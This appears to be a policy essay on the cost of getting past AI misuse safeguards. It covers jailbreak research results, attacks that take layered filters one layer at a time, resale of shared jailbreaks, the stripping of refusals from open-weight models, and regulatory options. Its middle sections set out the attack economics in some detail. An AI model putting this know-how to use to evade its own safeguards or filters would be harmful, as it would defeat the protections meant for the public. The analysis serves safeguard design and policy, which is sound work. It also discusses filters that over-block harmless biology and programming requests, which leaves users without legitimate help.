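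Despite the progress, AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for the report. It later needed six hours for GPT-5.5 and often only hours for Sol. These times don't show whether progress continued after the seven-hour result of 2025, because the later attacks concerned hacking instead of biology and AISI had inside access to Sol's safeguards. Davies, who calls hours a rough measure, says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress, so an hour of its work in 2026 probably achieves more than an hour did in 2024.

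A bound from random search can mislead, as the price of expert work shows. At a made-up wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's bound for Fable 5 and Sol. Few people have the necessary skill, and K is much higher for someone who must first spend a year learning it. Criminals can avoid learning it if they can buy a finished jailbreak from an expert.

### Whether a jailbreak damages the answers

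Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, an effect called the jailbreak tax. If the effect were large, an attacker could get past every safeguard and still receive poor advice.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lose when jailbroken, using 28 jailbreaks and five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, as a persistent attacker would. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1 per cent of its usual accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the study, lost 7.7 per cent with the most time to think. The weaker model often failed to understand disguised requests that the stronger models could follow.

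Accuracy fell more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed only memory. Across all the models, it fell by 21.8 per cent on the question set that needed the most reasoning and by 12 per cent on the one that needed the least. Small losses can also build up over a long project. If a model normally gets each step of a ten-step task right 90 per cent of the time, and one mistake ruins the result, it succeeds 35 per cent of the time. Lowering its accuracy at every step by 7.7 per cent would cut that to 16 per cent, although an attacker who can spot mistakes would ask again.

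An attacker can also choose a jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy less than average. The automated attack that got past Anthropic's filters reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2 per cent. With that reduction, the ten-step task would still succeed 28 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when they argue that a model is safe.

Jailbreaks may reduce a model's performance more on agent tasks. In a preliminary experiment on one such task, a selection of jailbreaks cut Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40 per cent. But OpenAI's results for Sol suggest that the best jailbreaks barely reduce performance on agent tasks either. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search for universal jailbreaks, then tested the best one on a set of hacking tasks that can take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, the model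 solved 83 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it. With the safeguards on, the attack initially succeeded on 10 per cent of the tasks, and after OpenAI's fixes it succeeded on none. The fixes stopped that attack but did not reduce what the model can do under other jailbreaks, so preventing misuse still depends on the safeguards blocking them.

### When layers multiply the work

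Fable 5 and Sol combine refusal training, filters and account reviews. As in ARI's example of five layers, how much the combination adds to K depends on whether an attacker has to get past all the layers at once. If three independent layers each let through one attempt in 100, getting past all of them at once takes about 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, tries. An attacker who can find a way past each layer separately needs only about 100 + 100 + 100, or 300.

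The lower figure applies if the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt and a way past one layer still works when combined with ways past the others. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested safeguards they had built and showed that attacking the layers in turn can succeed where a direct attack fails.

A provider can make it harder for attackers to find a way past each safeguard separately if it reveals less about why a request failed. OpenAI gave AISI live feedback that ordinary customers don't get, which probably brought the institute's task closer to 300 tries than to a million. But honest users also want to know why a request failed, and Anthropic tells Fable 5's users when a filter has blocked their request.

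Even an attacker with no feedback may need far fewer than a million tries if the layers have similar weaknesses. Suppose any attempt that gets past one layer has a 50% chance of getting past each of the other two. The attacker then needs 100 × 2 × 2, or 400 tries. Adding another layer of the same kind would double the number of tries, while adding an independent one would multiply it by 100. OpenAI trains Sol's refusals on biology separately from its filters so that the same request is less likely to get past both.

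More tries also raise the risk of getting caught. If a provider closed an account after 50 blocked attempts, someone who needed 300 tries would use up six accounts, and someone who needed a million would use up 20,000. Closing accounts therefore deters attackers much more when the other layers force them to make many attempts.

OpenAI similarly argues that useful help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges, and that an attacker's effort rises exponentially if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. This is true if one blocked request forces the attacker to start over. If the attacker can continue from the last successful step, the total effort is only the sum of the effort for each step. Fifty steps at 100 tries each would take 5,000 tries, which an automated attack could manage. A universal jailbreak would work at every step until the provider blocked it, so the attacker would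 not need to search for a new one each time.

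## Which attackers a raised cost stops, and for how long

Most of the time and money needed to break a safeguard is spent before the first success. A red team may spend hours of expert work or thousands of dollars looking for a universal jailbreak, then reuse it for little more than the price of an ordinary query. Which attackers a safeguard stops therefore depends partly on how many people and uses the initial time and money are spread across.

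### The first break and the later ones

Let F be the cost of finding a way through, and c the cost of each use after that. If m attackers share the method and each uses it n times, the average cost per use is

F/(m × n) + c.

Suppose F is $10,000 and c is $2. One person who needs ten answers pays $1,002 for each. If 1,000 people share the method and each needs ten answers, the cost per answer falls to $3, because F is spread over 10,000 answers while c is still $2.

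Film and music companies ran into the same problem with copy protection. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a 2002 paper by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers, rests on the assumptions that a few users will always manage to copy any widely sold work, that people will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them. If so, copy protection has to withstand the most skilled customer, because everyone else can wait for that customer's copy.

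Some protection is "break once, break everywhere", meaning that what someone learns by breaking one device opens all the others. DVD encryption was like this. The code that defeated it spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although US law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

A break matters more when people share it quickly. Biddle and colleagues point out that even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly. If people shared only within small, isolated groups, each group would need its own expert to break the protection, so even weak protection would work well.

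Safeguards on open-weight models mainly make work for the first attacker to remove them. Once somebody has removed a model's refusals and shared the altered copy, anyone can download it and run it offline. Casper (2025), in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, counted about 7,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that people had explicitly fine-tuned to lack safeguards. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release.

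The provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards after someone breaks them, as satellite television companies did when they replaced their broadcast keys every few seconds. If a provider blocks each jailbreak within a week, an attacker who needs the model for ten weeks may have to incur F ten times, unless a small variation on the old method still works. The provider is also more likely to notice a jailbreak that thousands of people use. This gives attackers a reason to keep a good one to themselves, which keeps m small.

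Some safeguards add to c instead of F by requiring each attacker to have their own verified account or credential, which they risk losing. Publishing a jailbreak doesn't give its readers an account or credential, so sharing reduces c much less than it reduces F.

### The rest of the attacker's bill

Query fees are often a small part of K, the circumvention cost. These invented figures show how the fees and other items add up for two people using the same jailbreak.

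| Item | Novice at home | Expert beyond the reach of the police |
|---|---|---|
| Query fees | $300 | $300 |
| 40 hours of work at $50 an hour | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Learning or hiring the skill | $5,000 | $0 |
| A 2 per cent chance of an arrest they would pay $200,000 to avoid | $4,000 | $0 |
| Total | $11,300 | $2,300 |

Of the barriers an attacker faces, the skill required is probably shrinking fastest. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that AI agents can help people remove the safeguards from open-weight biology models. If an agent can do the engineering, the attacker needs little more than money for computing.

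Safeguards can make an attack difficult more easily than they can make it risky for the attacker. ARI says that layered defences make an attack more difficult and expensive without raising the risk of punishment. That is true of a filter that only blocks requests, but less true when the provider logs blocked requests and knows who its customers are, because every failed attempt then leaves evidence.

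The attacker also has to pay for everything the model doesn't supply. Suppose getting past a safeguard costs $10,000. That may be nearly the whole cost of a fraud that needs only convincing text, but it adds just 5 per cent to the cost of a biological weapon that needs $200,000 of laboratory work. A financial barrier is therefore least effective against well-funded projects, some of which could do the most harm. It may still stop someone who has access to a laboratory but little money.

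### Three attackers and three barriers

There are no reliable figures for what real attackers would pay, so the budgets in this example are assumptions. A curious amateur will spend up to $100, including the value of their time. A criminal business expects the model's help to add $20,000 to the profit from one job, so it will pay anything less than that. A state agency has $10 million to spend. Getting past the safeguards is a one-time cost, and the criminals may be planning one job or ten.

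| Barrier | Amateur | Criminals, one job | Criminals, ten jobs | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| $30,000 | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| $3 million | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Not stopped |

The $30,000 barrier stops the criminals only if they can't reuse the method. If the provider blocked the method after every job, ten jobs worth $200,000 in total would cost them $300,000, and they would give up. Fast detection can therefore be as effective as a much stronger safeguard.

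Sharing a jailbreak lowers the cost to each attacker. Criminals could pay $30,000 for a jailbreak and sell it to 1,000 amateurs at $50 each, taking in $50,000. A jailbreak that is too expensive for any one amateur, or for criminals with only one job, is then a reasonable investment for a dealer. To prevent this, the provider has to block the jailbreak before the dealer sells 600 copies and recovers the $30,000, or make each buyer pay for something the dealer can't supply.

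The $300 barrier stops only amateurs, but that may still be useful. They are probably the largest group of attackers, and many kinds of harassment and petty fraud require no equipment besides the model. The barrier does less to prevent the worst outcomes, because few amateurs could finish a weapon even with the model's help.

Even $3 million is less than the state agency is willing to pay. It may never have to pay that, since its own specialists could provide the same help for less.

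These budgets also grow as models improve. If a better model added $200,000 to the profit from a job, the criminals would pay the $30,000 even for a single job. A developer therefore has to keep raising the cost just to stop the same people.

### Switching to the weakest comparable model

The analysis so far assumes that attackers can use only one model. If they can go elsewhere, the cost they face is min(K, K₀), where K₀ is the cost of their best alternative. K₀ may be very low because they can choose the comparable model with the weakest safeguards.

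The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the testing, and that DeepSeek occasionally refused but complied when the testers asked again. A long attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices.

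If K₀ is $50, every barrier in the table falls to $50 for an attacker who is willing to switch, and even the amateur can afford that. A $3 million barrier then stops such an attacker no better than a $300 one.

This overstates the problem in two ways. The $46 pays for an attempt, which may fail. And in the same 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. An attacker who needs something only the strongest model can do can't get it from another model for $50.

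Many amateurs also won't switch. Someone who asks out of curiosity may give up after a refusal. But switching doesn't take much determination, because providers offer some of these models online, and running one at home is getting easier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models' performance within a year.

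### How quickly a fixed barrier gets cheaper

A barrier also weakens without any competition, because computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. The Effective Altruism Forum post that put the cost of O'Brien and colleagues' 10,000 retraining steps at about $200 also estimates this decline, using two rates from Epoch AI. Hardware performance per dollar improves about 1.4-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance about threefold a year. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training by a factor of about 4.2 each year.

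If costs fall g-fold a year, a barrier that should still be worth B after t years has to start at

B × gᵗ.

For a safeguard to still cost $10,000 to undo in three years, it needs to cost about $27,000 to undo today if only hardware improves, since 1.4³ is about 2.7. With both kinds of progress, it needs to cost about $740,000 today. The required improvement over $200 is between 137-fold and 3,700-fold.

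This calculation relies on weak inputs. The $200 is the price of an attack that the data-filtered models largely withstood, so undoing the filter completely could cost more. It could also cost less, since Rosati and colleagues needed far fewer steps to retrain one of the filtered models. Both results come from models with about 7 billion weights, tested on questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous ability. The $200 also excludes wages and the work of collecting the texts that were filtered out.

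The faster rate of decline, 4.2-fold a year, is doubtful for a different reason. It includes a threefold gain from algorithms, which applies to training a new model to a given level. Someone who retrains an existing model cannot change its size or design, and benefits only from cheaper chips and better retraining methods. The 4.2-fold rate better fits the cost of training from scratch. The post estimates that Evo 2, the model of genetic sequences, cost about $10 million to train. At the faster rate, training an equivalent would cost less than $100,000 in the fourth year. At 1.4-fold a year, the cost would take nearly 14 years to fall that far.

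Model size could matter more than either rate. The post assumes that the cost C of undoing a safeguard follows

C = C₀ × (N/N₀)ᵏ,

where N is the number of weights, and C₀ is the cost for a model with N₀ weights. The exponent k is the unknown. If k is 1, cost rises in proportion to size, and the $200 becomes about $28,600 for a model with a trillion weights. That is just enough for the slower decline and far too little for the faster one. If k is one half, the cost is only about $2,400. The post found no published measurements of k for any safeguard.

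### The lag of open-weight models

For a hosted model, the arrival of an open-weight rival matters more than this gradual decline. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long that takes by finding when a publicly available proprietary model first reached each major open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

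A lag measured this way grows until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

*How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis from May 2026, found that open models lag by roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests may well be the better guide to what an attacker would get.

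The lag in hacking also looks longer than Raschka's three months. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Barry's figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

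The lag produces a sudden drop in K₀. Suppose a new hosted model can do something no other model can, its safeguards cost $30,000 to get past, and the next best source is an expert who charges $50,000. The barrier is then $30,000. If an open-weight model offers the same help for $50 six months later, the barrier falls 600-fold at once. Even a 4.2-fold annual decline would only have halved it in that time.

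If the developer had spent enough to raise K to $3 million, the barrier would have been the expert's $50,000 fee during those six months and $50 afterwards. The stronger safeguard wouldn't have made the protected period any longer. To lengthen it, somebody has to delay the open-weight rival or release it without the dangerous ability.

The past lag is only a rough guide to the next one. AISI cautions that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in spring 2026. The figures also cover only hacking. Raschka measures the lag from when a model becomes publicly available, so a developer that first shares the model privately with defenders gives them extra time beyond the measured lag.

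### What defenders can do with a few months

The time between a dangerous ability first appearing in a model and becoming widely available is sometimes called an adaptation buffer. For hacking, AISI describes this gap as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. On this view, a safeguard can be very useful even if it eventually fails.

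The clearest example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and restricted to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete cyberattacks by itself, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues published the paper through Anthropic, which sells a competing model and has an interest in showing that its restrictions worked. Still, finding that many vulnerabilities in about five months is a substantial result.

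Flaws still have to be fixed after they are found, though. If software makers could fix 2,000 flaws a month, a three-month lag would give them time to fix 6,000 of the 10,000, and a five-month lag would give them time to fix them all. Any further months of lag would be worth much less.

A fix also has to reach users, and publishing it can help attackers in the meantime. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its maker had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Defenders who find flaws early but deliver fixes slowly can therefore lose part of the time they gained.

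Some defenders may not use the time, because the losses fall on someone else. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) compares banks in different countries. In the United States, a bank had to refund a disputed cash-machine withdrawal unless it could prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and suffered widespread fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. A software maker that pays nothing when its customers are hacked is in a similar position, and a longer buffer gives it no new reason to hurry.

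Anderson also explains why even a diligent defender can miss the flaw an attacker finds. Suppose a large program has a million flaws. In a year, a defender with enormous resources finds 100,000 of them, and an attacker working in their spare time finds one. The chance that the defender has already found that flaw is 10 per cent. Anderson assumes that different testers find different flaws. If both sides search with similar AI models, they may find many more of the same flaws, and a head start would then help defenders more than it did in 2001.

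Others doubt that withholding a model achieves much. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, agrees with the Five Eyes intelligence alliance that organisations should prepare for attackers who have these abilities. That is sensible advice, but preparing takes time, so the delay from withholding a model still has some value.

Safeguards also hinder defenders. The filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 after the Amazon researchers' jailbreak also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Biddle and colleagues observed that copy protection made a song less useful than a pirated copy, so stronger protection could drive honest customers away, and that programs requiring a dongle lost sales to programs that didn't. Similarly, a security team that keeps getting refusals may switch to GLM-5.3, which is a weaker model and isn't covered by the hosted provider's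 safeguards.

A filter can keep costing honest users money after it has stopped preventing much damage. Suppose one prevents $5 million of damage a month while no comparable model is available, and costs honest users $1 million a month in lost work. If a comparable open-weight model is released after six months and the damage prevented then falls to $200,000 a month, the filter will have produced a net benefit of $24 million by then, but will produce a net loss of $800,000 every month afterwards. If it stays in place for more than another two and a half years, its total cost will exceed the damage it prevented.

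How much a lag of a few months helps also depends on the field. A company can repair a program in days, while building vaccine factories or improving ventilation in public buildings takes years. A lag of three to seven months may be enough for some of the most urgent software repairs, but it is too short for most of the defensive preparation against a biological attack. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of open-weight models would therefore help more in biology, if it can be done reliably in large models.

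### How much protection is worth buying

The standard answer from security economics is surprisingly low. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a company that could lose an amount L if an attack on its data succeeds, weighted by the chance that somebody attacks. The attack succeeds with probability v if the company spends nothing more on security, and with probability S(z, v) if it spends z. The company should choose the z that makes

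S(z, v) × L + z

as small as possible, which means spending until another dollar of security prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

Suppose the expected loss is $1 million. Spending $250,000 on security halves it, and spending $500,000 cuts it to a third. The total cost, counting both spending and the remaining expected loss, is $1 million with no spending, $750,000 with the smaller budget and about $833,000 with the larger one. If security keeps improving along the same curve, the best budget is $250,000, a quarter of the original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb show that for two broad classes of such curves, the best budget never exceeds 37 per cent of the expected loss. They also show that it can be wise to spend little or nothing on the most vulnerable data, because protecting it costs too much.

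The model assumes that each extra dollar spent on defence makes an attack a little less likely to succeed, but safeguards against misuse may work in jumps. If the only attacker will pay up to $20,000, raising K from $300 to $15,000 achieves nothing, but raising it to $30,000 ends the threat. A developer facing an expected loss of $1 million should then be willing to spend $600,000 to raise K from $15,000 to $30,000, well over the model's 37 per cent of the expected loss. The model also keeps the number of attacks fixed, although much of the benefit of a higher cost is that fewer people try.

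Comparing the cost of safeguards with the expected loss fails more seriously when one successful attack could be a catastrophe. Gordon and Loeb exclude such cases because they assume a company that is indifferent between a certain loss and a gamble with the same average loss. Few people would be indifferent between paying $100 million and accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that does $1 trillion of damage, although the average loss is the same. A society could reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid the pandemic, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. The probability is also close to a guess, and if it were really 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $1 billion.

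The developer would calculate a much lower figure for itself. Suppose it would go bankrupt after losing $20 billion. A 1 in 10,000 chance of that is an expected loss of $2 million, and 37 per cent of it is $740,000. The same percentage of the public's expected loss is $37 million. Anderson warns of trouble wherever the party that could protect a system isn't the one that suffers when protection fails. A developer could follow the model perfectly, with no apparent mistake in its accounts, and still spend only a fiftieth of what even this cautious formula recommends for the public.

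## How to write rules for safeguards that can be broken

A developer that bears only a small share of the losses from misuse will probably spend too little on preventing it, which gives governments a reason to set rules. A rule can ban an outcome, such as a model helping someone make a weapon. It can require safeguards to withstand a specified kind of attacker to a set level, as measured in a test. Or it can require practices, such as running filters, hiring outside auditors and reporting incidents.

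### Banning the outcome

A rule that "the model shall not assist anyone in making a biological weapon" is short and easy to defend in public. A single harmful answer proves a breach, but no amount of testing can prove compliance, because an untested prompt may still work. Amer and colleagues advise against telling developers that a system must never produce a kind of text defined by what it means or does, because no inspection of outputs can enforce such a rule exactly.

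A developer that took the ban literally would have to refuse nearly all biology requests or keep its model off the market. Most would probably carry on as before and hope the regulator pursued other developers first. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested for its December 2025 report, so the ban would have put all of their developers in breach at the time. The regulator would then have had to choose whom to punish, and developers would have learned little about how much protection was enough.

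Bans on outcomes work better when they cover an agent's actions, such as connecting to a hospital's network, if the provider's monitor can detect and stop every such action.

Lawmakers can also make developers pay for the harm their models help to cause. A developer would then weigh the cost of better safeguards against the damages it expects to pay. This fits breakable safeguards quite well because it doesn't require them to be perfect. But victims may be unable to trace an attack to a model, especially if the attacker combined answers from several companies' models. And bankruptcy still limits what a company can lose, however large the disaster.

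### Requiring a level of resistance

Amer and colleagues recommend writing each rule as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and adversary. The rule should also name the people who review the cases it gets wrong.

These details matter because a developer could truthfully publish very different figures for the same safeguard. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection attacks, which use specially written inputs to get round a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed 99.9 per cent of the time.

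A clause of this kind might read as follows. All its numbers are invented.

> Before releasing a model, and every 90 days while offering it, the developer shall pay an independent team to attack its safeguards against biological weapons. The team shall have the same access as the public, with up to 20 accounts, 200 hours of expert work and $50,000 for other costs. It shall then try its best methods on 200 harmful requests that neither it nor the developer has seen. No more than four may produce an answer that biologists judge correct and useful. The safeguards shall block no more than 20 of 1,000 ordinary requests from biology students and researchers.

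The limit of four allows for luck. Safeguards that let through 5 per cent of such requests would let through ten out of 200 on average, with less than a 3 per cent chance of letting through four or fewer. The last sentence prevents a developer from passing by refusing all of biology.

A hosted model such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 might pass the first part. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking it before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, but the first part is stricter because five useful answers are enough to fail it. The model would have failed the second part, because at launch it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic later cut these blocks by about 85 per cent. If the original filter had stopped 95 per cent of the test's ordinary requests, the new one would still stop about 14 per cent, seven times the 2 per cent limit. The regulator would have to decide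 whether the limit is too strict or the filter is too broad. The developer could give verified researchers fuller access, but the team would then need to test whether attackers could get verified too.

A pass would show only that one team failed to break the safeguards. At $200 an hour, its work and expenses would come to $90,000, but another attacker might find a cheaper method. The clause also counts answers to single requests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who splits a task into permitted parts. The regulator could ask the team to complete whole projects using its 20 accounts, with an open-weight model as a helper. But perhaps no useful hosted model would pass that test for tasks made of common parts.

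With an open-weight model, "the same access as the public" includes the weights, so the team could switch off any filters and remove the refusals for a few dollars. A model that had the dangerous knowledge would then fail within hours. Data filtering would help, but perhaps not enough. One data-filtered model largely withstood 10,000 steps of retraining, which cost about $200. The team could afford 250 times as much, though it would also have to collect the texts that had been filtered out.

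An open-weight model would therefore pass mainly if it lacked the ability to give useful answers. The clause measures the safeguards of a hosted model and the capability of an open-weight one. This difference follows from what each kind of release gives an attacker, but the developer of a highly capable open-weight model might have to keep the weights private to comply.

Repeating the test every 90 days also makes little sense for weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. The developer can't repair those copies, so the test before release has to allow for attackers' falling costs. If costs fall 1.4-fold a year, the team needs about $137,000 today to match what $50,000 will buy an attacker in three years. If they fall 4.2-fold a year, it needs about $3.7 million.

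Any fixed test gives developers a reason to prepare for the test instead of for attackers. Keeping the 200 requests secret and varying the attacks both help. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because providers tend to block the exact wording of well-known ones. A weak testing team is a harder problem, because its failure to break a safeguard looks the same as the safeguard being strong. The regulator could check the team by also giving it a system with known weaknesses, and discard the team's results if it missed them.

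### Requiring a practice

It is much easier to check whether a company has hired an auditor than whether its model would withstand an unknown attack. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. To comply, a developer would install the filters the rules specify, keep records, pay for audits and report incidents by the deadline.

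A company could do all this and still sell a model that attackers can easily break, because its filter may not be a good one. A law that names particular defences may also keep companies paying for them after attackers have found a way round them. Governments can update a list of practices, but probably more slowly than attackers update their methods.

Audits have a similar weakness. Suppose a careful audit costs $500,000 and often finds problems, while a quick one costs $50,000 and rarely does. A company that only needs a signature will choose the quick one. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that a credible audit market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Both commentaries come from people who sell audits and might gain from stricter entry rules, but companies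 still have an incentive to choose a lenient auditor.

Practices such as incident reporting can still reveal real attacks that a resistance test misses, because the test covers only the attacks its designers thought of. A regulator could use the incident reports to write a harder test the following year.

### Which forms the current texts use

Governments have mostly chosen to write rules about practices. Bengio and colleagues found in November 2025 that the few official frameworks for general-purpose AI focused on transparency and risk assessment, and that at least 12 companies had published their own safety frameworks.

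The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the riskiest models for safeguards that can withstand attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, but each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the Code accepts that developers can hardly monitor open-weight models after release and encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users about the risks.

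California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, but the company chooses the thresholds. The duty to follow the framework matters because companies can easily ignore a voluntary one. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models of the time without publishing an assessment against its own framework. A law like SB 53 can make such commitments binding, but this also gives cautious companies a reason to commit to less.

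In the United States, leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons
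- an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure someone fixes the problems it finds
- an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

These are practices, except for one rule that bans an outcome. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. This rule concerns what a model does by itself more than what it tells a customer, so a company could enforce much of it by restricting the model's tools and network connections.

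The accord doesn't define a working control. An auditor could check that a filter is switched on, that it blocks 90 per cent of a list of known jailbreaks, or that it withstands a skilled team's attacks for a month. All three could reasonably be called an assessment, though they measure very different things.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports the dates the companies later agreed to. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

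The January standards are the best opportunity to add a level of resistance, since a company could specify an attacker, a budget and an error rate in them, though the published commitment doesn't require this. The standards are also internal, so six companies could each adopt a different level. If one sets a much lower level than the others, attackers can use its model.

The accord creates no new legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises some of its terms as "police yourselves".

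The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, is even looser. The Next Web reported that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

| Text | Main form | What it leaves open |
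|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Practices, with a general demand for resistance | How much risk is acceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Practices | The company's thresholds and safeguards |
| White House accord | Practices, with one ban on an outcome | What counts as a working control |
| Standards due by 31 January 2027 | Each company decides | The attacker, the test and the error rate |
| Paris Call | Practices | When outside testing is appropriate |

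None of these texts sets a common budget and pass mark, as the sample clause does. That omission makes them easier to sign, but an outsider can't use them to decide whether a particular model is safe enough to release.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The most forceful government action so far didn't rely on any of these texts. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to the models, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

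*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives the letter's two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is an export regulation that lets the department require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service. Reuters, which obtained the letter, reported that the department feared use by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

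The stated ground was therefore possible use by foreign intelligence services, not a failure to meet a safeguard standard. A jailbreak appears to have triggered the order. Mayer Brown cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials about a way past the models' safeguards. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official gave another reason, blaming Anthropic's response to the reported problems.

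Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed only minor software flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts backed the company in an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*). On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. After a review, it lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then, Anthropic had agreed to additional safeguards.

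The order's legal basis was new. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some lawmakers thought it lacked that power. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

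Amer and colleagues ask anyone who proposes a system or a restriction to answer three questions. One is what, precisely, is being assured. The June order blocked foreign access but set no level of resistance that would have made the models acceptable, so other developers couldn't tell how good their own safeguards had to be.

They also ask what harm the restriction might do. Refusing or withdrawing help can be dangerous if someone needs it to recognise a threat or find a remedy. In this case, the shutdown cut off security teams along with any foreign spies.

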